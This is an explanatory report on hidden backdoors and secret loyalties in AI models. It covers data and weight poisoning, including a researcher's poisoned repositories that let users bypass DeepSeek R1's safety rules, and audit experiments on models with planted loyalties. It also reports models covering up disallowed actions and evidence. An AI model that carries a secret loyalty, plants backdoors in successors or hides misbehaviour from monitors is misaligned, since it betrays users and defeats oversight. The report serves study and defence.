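# Does open multinational development of powerful AI reduce the risk of hidden backdoors?

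## What a hidden backdoor in an AI system is, and who could plant one

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a behaviour, or a means of access, that someone has deliberately planted, has not disclosed and can use later. Ordinary software has had backdoors for decades, the simplest being an undocumented password in a login routine. The stakes are larger with AI because governments and companies use a small number of models to write code, analyse intelligence and help build further models, and anyone who secretly controlled one of those models could influence all of that work. Some people hope that developing powerful AI openly, or jointly among several countries, would make backdoors harder to plant or easier to detect. Whether they are right depends first on how a model acquires its behaviour.

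### How a model gets its behaviour

In a conventional program, a programmer writes an instruction to reject a wrong password, and another programmer can read it. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants learn from examples instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides their development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The training code adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts the same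 weights further, using smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and a scheme of rewards and penalties. Finally, the developers surround the model with other software and usually add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. They continue to make updates after release.

Everything a model learns, at any stage of training, is stored in its weights. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of these numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "when this phrase appears, do that". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a set of proposals addressed to the US government, notes that security tools can flag a change to the code of conventional software, whereas a behaviour that a model learned from doctored examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

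An expert with access to a large model's weights can find some of what is hidden in them, but nobody can yet read the whole model and certify that it contains nothing else. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron in the model's base version, so the auditor needs a clean base version. A team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to explain fully how such networks work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had turned towards research likely to help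 with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Backdoors, secret loyalties and integrity

Banerjee and Aarne take the word "integrity" from information security, where it is used alongside confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system stays up). A system has integrity if nobody has altered it secretly or without authority. This definition rules out tampering by a hacker, who has no authority to change the model, and also a change ordered by a chief executive who has that authority but keeps the change secret.

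Banerjee and Aarne separate attacks that make a model worse from attacks that turn it to the attacker's use. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose the first kind, but a model that serves the attacker's purposes may still perform well on them. The crudest version of the second kind is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough sensitive questions. A behaviour tied to a trigger, such as a phrase that makes a coding assistant produce insecure code, is harder to find because the model seems normal to a tester who never hits on the trigger. They regard the secret loyalty as the gravest long-term threat.

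*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its principal, without this being disclosed to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, unlike misaligned goals that emerge in training without anyone wanting them. The loyalty must also be hidden, unlike a preference in a developer's published rules for the model, which critics and customers can read and object to. Where the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty does not matter, this report uses "hidden override" for either, since both give one party control that the others do not know about.

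*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, briefly describes two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to classify loyalties. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from lying dormant until the attacker's chosen trigger appears to having the model assess every situation for itself. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help its principal. A coding assistant that inserts one particular flaw on reading one particular string is narrow on both dimensions, and is a familiar kind of backdoor. A model that is broad on both would resemble a human mole. A loyalty could also combine narrow activation with broad action, as when a password wakes a model that then uses its own judgement.

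How narrow or broad a backdoor is affects how easily auditors can find it. A narrow trigger could be almost any string of characters, so testers cannot try them all. A broad loyalty has more chances to show in the model's behaviour, and because only a finite number of actors could plausibly be its principal, auditors can at least test whether the model favours particular governments or companies. Kwon and colleagues see this as a starting point for defenders, but it is a modest one so far. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models whose loyalties escaped auditors working only from inputs and outputs.

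It is uncertain how soon the broad kind will be possible. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might acquire them soon. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude and other models had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey treats these as misalignment, not as service to a hidden principal, but both draw on some of the same skills.

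### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering contested questions, behavior that resembled a loyalty to him. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The search appeared in the reasoning that the model displays to users, but the system prompt did not mention Musk.

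The behaviour was erratic. For another user, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and chose "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

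xAI treated all this as unintended. The company wrote that it was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July it explained that Grok 4, having no opinion of its own but knowing that xAI had made it, went looking for what the company or Musk might have said. Meanwhile xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis. Willison had already guessed at much the same cause.

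If that account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because nobody set out to create one. Outsiders could check some of the account, since the searches were visible and the model would recite its system prompt on request, but they could not check the training. As The Decoder pointed out, xAI had not published a system card, the document in which other developers describe a model's training data and methods. A model trained to defer to Musk might have produced exactly the same log as one that had inferred on its own that it should.

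### Who could plant one

An outsider can most easily plant a backdoor through the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get past the model's safety rules. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the larger models did not require more documents.

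Filtering helps less than one might expect, and Banerjee and Aarne do the sum. Those 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose a developer trains a model of 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, and its filter catches 99.9% of the poison. The attacker must now plant a thousand times as much:

287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens, or about 0.00029% of the data.

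This extrapolates a finding about small models to one nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, so it illustrates the problem rather than measuring it. But it does suggest that a dataset being public is little reassurance by itself. However, the outsider's planted text may be filtered out or may not have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such a blunt method could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

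Insiders can tamper with training more precisely. Most post-training data is private, so altering it generally requires access to the company's systems, and someone with that access can study the filters and write examples that get past them. An intruder or insider could also train a backdoored model elsewhere and replace the genuine model's weights with the backdoored ones. Banerjee and Aarne rate employees as moderately likely attackers, whether they act for a foreign intelligence service, out of conviction or from a grudge.

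They count a project's leaders among the insiders but single them out for scrutiny. Senior executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal review that ought to catch them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* goes further and ranks leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, above government officials and foreign adversaries. This is a problem for closed companies, because the people who run a company generally control its internal safeguards.

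Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among potential attackers because of their budgets, motives and record of attacks on industrial and nuclear facilities. They mainly have in mind foreign intelligence services breaking into American companies. For a multinational project, the host state is the more delicate case because it may not need to break in. The computers are on its territory, and its laws bind the staff.

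The last candidate is an earlier AI system. Models already write code for their developers and generate training data for their successors, and they could plant a backdoor through either. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model could tamper with the next one for its own ends. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive instead tells an AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to the one after. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* notes that these routes can also combine. For example, a foreign power might recruit an employee, who might then use a compromised model.

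Banerjee and Aarne add terrorist organisations, which they think are fairly likely to try but less likely to succeed. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals because ransomware pays better. These rankings are based on motive and means because few actual attacks are on record, and one of those was by Pliny, who acted alone.

### Open, consortium, closed and secret development

Each of these potential attackers needs access to the work and has reason to fear certain observers. It therefore matters who can see, change and rebuild the work, and this differs between forms of development.

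| Form of development | Who can see the work | Who can change it | Who can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: code, data, weights and training records are public | Anyone | The project controls the official version; anyone can alter a copy | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Consortium: several countries or organisations govern the project | Members, as far as their agreement allows, and sometimes the public | Whoever the members put in charge | Members that hold the full records and enough computing power |
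| Closed: one organisation discloses the product but not how it was made | Its staff and any reviewers it admits | Its staff | That organisation |
| Secret: outsiders do not know of the project, its stage or its capabilities | Those inside | Those inside | Those inside |

Developers often call a model open source when they have published only its weights. Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" for these models and give Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Outsiders can run such a model, probe it and alter their own copies, but without the data and the training code they cannot rebuild it or see what went into it. Even the Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" where the data itself is missing, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this remains contested. The dispute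 matters for backdoors because an outsider would plant one through the data.

Full openness also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows the filter can design poisoned data to pass it. A fully open project publishes its filter. Developers also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a backdoor discovered later will remain in copies that nobody updates. And the right to rebuild a leading model is of little use to most people who have it, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

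Openness and multinational development are separate matters. OLMo is fully open, including its training data, but comes from a single American institute, Ai2. BigScience, a collaboration of researchers from many countries, released BLOOM's weights, data and code under a licence that restricts some uses. A joint project can also be secret, as when the United States, Britain and Canada worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War without telling their own publics. Membership does not guarantee access to the work either, since a country may pay its share and receive a finished product that it cannot inspect.

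So neither label establishes much about whether a system hides something. To judge any attempt to show that it hides nothing, one has to know what the inspectors examine, who they are, what reference they compare it with, and what they must still take on trust. Grok 4's inspectors were customers and journalists, who examined answers, displayed reasoning and a system prompt. The prompt was also their only reference. They had to rely on xAI's explanation of how the model came to take Musk's views into account.

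## Test models with planted loyalties: what auditors could find

The people who examined Grok 4 had no known answer to check their findings against, so they could not tell a planted loyalty from an accidental one. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a hidden behaviour in a test model and checking whether auditors can find it. They can also vary the auditors' access, from the model's answers alone to its weights and training data.

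### Questioning a model from outside

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published the experiment closest to the worry about secret loyalties, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their test models were versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each was loyal to one politician, called A in the paper. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit A if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new test conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when the user met the condition. They showed it in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the user did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 in 100 when the politician was someone else.

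Lamerton and Roger then tested their auditors at five levels of knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that the objective might be loyalty to somebody. At level 3 the auditor also knew what condition activated the loyalty, but not whom it served. At level 4 the auditor knew whom it served, but not the condition. At level 5 the auditor knew both and only had to confirm them.

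The researchers tried five fixed techniques at each level. The simplest was to ask the model outright. In two others, the auditor wrote the start of the model's answer, or the start of private notes in which it planned the answer, and let the model continue. In the fourth, the auditor dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of raw text. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's messages as well as its own, so its own questions might lead it to an admission. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, and the researchers checked every apparent success by hand.

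At levels 1 to 3 these techniques found nothing. Counting four further 7B versions that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison, seven models gave 3,150 answers without a single detection. Even knowing the condition that woke the loyalty did not help. Knowing the principal helped a little, as the results for the three main models at level 4 show:

| Technique (30 answers each) | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
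|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuing raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The best figure, 17%, is five answers out of 30, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so no single cell deserves much weight. But the contrast between levels 3 and 4 fits Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that defenders should start from a list of plausible principals.

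Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model while other AI systems score the transcripts. In 20 audits of each model at each level, Petri could not reliably tell models trained to be loyal from untrained ones until level 5. At that level, a manual check found loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and in 50% of audits of the 7B model. However, the untrained 1.5B model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Without the untrained model for comparison, an auditor might have concluded that a model had a planted loyalty when it did not.

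To rule out this sort of false alarm, the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place. The fixed techniques drew out loyal behaviour 18% of the time for A and 4% to 8% for the others. So an auditor who already suspects a particular loyalty has a fair way to test for it, but one with no suspect would have to work through combinations of principal and condition. With a hundred principals and a hundred conditions, at 20 Petri audits per combination, that would take 200,000 audits.

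The samples were small. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so Petri may have failed partly because there was less to find. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. They did not try white-box methods, but suggested that others test such methods on their models.

### What access to the weights added

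Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already let auditors look inside a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their test model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to reward models during training. Four teams of researchers, who did not know this, had to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only the model's outputs failed. One tool that worked was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that a person can label. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The experiment was a strong argument for access, but it could not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because every successful team had both.

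A larger benchmark makes access to the weights look less useful to auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models differed in how they learned their behaviour and how hard they were trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model with one extra tool at a time and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous test.

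With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings supplied by another AI system, raised this to 58.0%. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the tougher training against confession.

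Some of the failures were the investigator's. In one model, which cheated on impossible coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking about puzzles in general. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead. Sheshadri and colleagues think this gap may narrow as investigators improve. Their investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even by 2025 standards, so a more capable one might find more with the same access to the weights.

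One of the 14 behaviours resembles a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

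Success depended at least as much on how the models had learned their behaviour as on the tools. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real backdoored model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that even their hard models may be easier to audit than real backdoored ones, because fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour tends to leave a concentrated trace.

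That trace is easiest to see when the model is compared with a clean copy. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base version, using only the probabilities that each assigns to the next word. Across 108 poisoned models and 141 tasks that an attacker might have targeted, this method identified the right task more often than methods that compared the two models' internal activity. The internal methods ranked every targeted task among their top three candidates only when the auditor also had other fine-tuned models known to be clean, which few auditors would have. In both this study and *AuditBench*, examining a model's internals was less useful than having a good comparison or a good set of prompts.

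The most encouraging white-box results come from linear probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments on deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" models, in which probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes. But such a probe flags a model only when it is about to misbehave, so it would not find a backdoor that stayed dormant during an audit. It is also unclear whether a probe would work on a model trained to evade it.

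### Scanners for hidden triggers

Some tools try to find the trigger before anyone uses it. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026, relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It has the suspect model produce text freely, looks for recurring phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in a way that suggests a backdoor. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know what the trigger might be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a planted behaviour of writing insecure code. The models in the evaluation had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner has no formal guarantee, and because it looks mainly for fixed triggers, it may miss those that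 vary with the context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor was triggered by users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not itself have triggered the backdoor.

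An audit is much easier once the auditor knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained certain words. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them might not remove the backdoor.

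In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that someone able to edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without retraining it, by changing a very small part of the network. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. They are most reliable when they can compare the weights with the originals, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It warned that models a company develops for itself are also exposed, since an intruder could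 reach the weights through a compromised account or storage system.

Anthropic takes a similar view of its own tools. It runs monitors that rely partly on translating a model's internal activity into readable text. In a December 2026 update from the interpretability team, Lindsey reported good progress on this translation but judged the tools too unreliable, for now, to be the main defence.

### Searching the training data

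Lamerton and Roger had more success auditing the training data than the finished models. They trained three more 7B models on mixtures in which the planted conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. These models still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the conversations where it was meant to appear. Conversational audits using Petri drew out the loyalty in only three of 300 attempts, all at level 5.

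An AI monitor then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for concern on a scale of one to five. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. This fell to three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These numbers are tiny, but auditors would accept two false alarms for one real discovery. The monitor also didn't need to know who the principal was, whereas the other auditors had failed at levels 1 to 3 because they lacked that knowledge.

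This was easier in the experiment than it might be in practice, because the planted conversations stood out by openly encouraging political violence and because they were common. A hundred conversations from the most diluted mixture should include about three planted ones, and the monitor gave its top rating to one.

Poison in a real dataset could be far rarer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even in larger models trained on more clean text. It was a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

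For anyone searching a dataset, this means that adding clean data offers little protection and makes the poison harder to find. Take the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model, and suppose that all the documents are about as long as the malicious ones, at 1,150 tokens. The dataset then holds some 87 billion documents. An auditor who read a million of them at random would have this chance of meeting even one of the 250:

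1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 87,000,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

Spot checks therefore won't work, and the auditor has to screen every document by machine. But a screen that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce 87 million false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne think the search becomes more manageable if the auditor knows what behaviour to look for, such as writing insecure code, and can search for the documents used to train the model to do it.

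Later work by Zhang (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested backdoors in AI agents that act on a user's computer, rather than backdoors that make a model output gibberish. Poisoning a few parts per million of the pre-training data still had some effect, even though the later stages of training were clean. The effect grew with size across three models, which is worrying, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

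Some planted data also looks harmless to both human and machine readers. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates innocuous text, and another model built from the same base acquires the trait by training on it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a related technique that got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was targeting. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no method that detects either technique. They recommend recording which model generated each piece of artificial data. An auditor who saw nothing wrong with the text might still notice that it came from a suspect source.

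Such records matter more as developers build on each other's work. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and developers often start from somebody else's. An open project may have many such borrowed parts, made by people its developers have never met, but outsiders can at least see the list of parts.

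### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

For some kinds of model, better tools will not settle whether a model has a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the company wants a secret way to get any application approved.

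Write +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Honest training gives a classifier *h*. The dishonest company instead delivers a classifier *g* and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and work out a slightly altered version *x′* for which the decision flips:

*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, which covers any audit anyone could realistically run.

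Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given such a backdoor without detection by an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs. Even if the auditor could query the versions with and without the backdoor, they could not find an input on which the two differ. A little more training by the bank might not remove the backdoor.

Their result against an auditor with the weights is stronger but covers only a method called random Fourier features and simple neural networks with one hidden layer. For these, the auditor could have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, and still be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the newest encryption.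 The proof for neural networks assumes that hidden clusters in random graphs are hard to find.

In this second construction, the company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. Publishing the code, data and weights would not expose the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together by a procedure that works as long as at least one party is honest. The members of a consortium could do this without trusting each other. They would still need proof that the training run had used those numbers, and such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself.

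Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out an efficient scanner that works on every model. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a frontier language model, which has many layers and is trained differently. Goldwasser and colleagues left other training methods as an open question.

Two of the same researchers later found a way round the problem for some tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not one can see them. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100 (so that 108 counts as 8) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of sums. A user who wants 3 + 5 never asks for it directly. The user picks a random number, say 41, asks the program for 3 + 41 and for 5 − 41, and then asks it to add the two results:

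44 + 64 = 108, which is 8 modulo 100

Each of the three answers has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats the process with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the errors almost disappear, even though the user never learns which sums were corrupted.

The trick works because addition links the answer to one question with the answers to others chosen at random. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks in which the right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. Its defences need no access to the weights and no assumption about the model's honesty, but they do need an assumption about the task, and the paper shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. Nobody has found a comparable formula linking the right answer to one legal or programming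 question with the right answers to others, so the method does not yet help with a chatbot. Defences for language models have only experimental support. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of retraining that, without knowledge of the trigger, removed backdoors better than earlier methods, and it warns that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them.

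### What open weights and open data give an auditor

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test it for as long as they like, without the developer limiting or watching the tests. They can also be sure that the model stays the same throughout, which a customer of an online service cannot. The raw-text and user-message techniques that did best in *AuditBench* require control over exactly what goes into the model, which a commercial chat service might not offer. With the weights, an auditor who suspects a loyalty to a particular government has a reasonable chance of testing that suspicion. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor will probably find nothing and will not know how strongly that suggests the model has no hidden loyalty.

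If the developer has also published the base version, the auditor can compare it with the model under audit and see what changed. This is good protection against an intruder who alters a model on its way to the user, but it won't reveal a backdoor already in the base version, because both copies would contain it.

Open data lets auditors look for a backdoor without first guessing its trigger or its principal, because the planted examples may show both. Auditors can also trace suspicious behaviour to the documents that caused it and, if they have enough computing power, train a comparison model without those documents. Open data is most useful when the developer is honest and an outsider has poisoned the data. A dishonest developer would leave the planted examples out of the published set, and auditors with only that set and the finished weights could not reliably detect the omission.

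## Closed AI companies: internal safeguards and outside reviewers

A closed developer doesn't publish its training data and usually doesn't publish its weights. To persuade a customer or a foreign government that its model has no hidden backdoors, it can describe its internal controls and let outsiders inspect its work. The controls work mainly against people whom the company's leaders would also want to stop. The outsiders who carried out reviews in 2026 were mostly looking for problems other than backdoors.

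### Controls inside the company

The best understood control is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Write *H* for the function, *W* for the weights the developer approved and *W′* for the weights now running on a server. The check is whether

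*H*(*W′*) = *H*(*W*)

If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check regularly on deployed models, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The check protects well against an intruder or employee who swaps the genuine weights for poisoned ones, but it can't detect a backdoor introduced during training, because *W* already contains the backdoor and the fingerprints will still match.

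During training there is no fixed value to compare with, since the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep a full record of each step, including the weights, the batch of data and the random numbers, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A rough sum shows why. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce

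2 TB × 100,000 = 200,000 TB, or 200 petabytes,

for the weights alone. Developers save occasional snapshots instead. The weights would have changed between two snapshots anyway, so a difference between them is no sign of tampering.

A company can publish the fingerprint *H*(*W*) and report that its servers match it, but a customer who receives only the model's answers cannot compute the fingerprint to check this.

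Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive step alone. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to the training data or its filters, and any release of a model, with an independent check that the model going into service is the one they approved. Code review applies the same idea to software by having a colleague read a change before it takes effect. The appendix on monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such reviews among the measures that can block misbehaviour by the company's own models. Approvals and reviews are a real obstacle to a lone employee who has a grudge or is paid by someone abroad. They are less effective against two employees working together, or a manager who chooses both approvers. If an AI system writes the change and a copy of it does the review, the review adds no independent judgement. A reviewer who reads only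 code will also miss a backdoor in the data.

A developer can keep tamper-evident logs, in storage that nobody can overwrite, of who changed a dataset, which filters ran, who approved a release and which tests the approver had seen. These logs help investigators trace poisoning once they know about it, and may deter an employee who fears prosecution. But their usefulness depends on what the developer chooses to record, and AI systems may interfere with them. In an October 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

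If developers keep copies of the data in several places, each with its own fingerprint, they can detect an intruder who alters one of them. Comparing copies won't reveal poison that was in the data before it was copied, because all the copies will match. Developers can also test their filters by inserting samples they know to be malicious. If these get through, somebody may have weakened or replaced the filter. The test reveals little about whether the filter would catch kinds of poison that the developer has not thought of.

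A company's leaders are the hardest people to control. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, among other corporate frauds, as a precedent for power without accountability. The precedent is apt because Volkswagen planted a hidden behaviour in its own cars, using software that recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions during them.

Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, and AI research systems that refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while trying to seize power. It puts more hope in arrangements that no leader can cancel alone, such as government oversight, which is an argument for involving outsiders.

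### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. METR reviewed two parts of it that autumn, on quite different terms.

The first review, of 20 October, dealt with misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic wrote, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version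 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For the second, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

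METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

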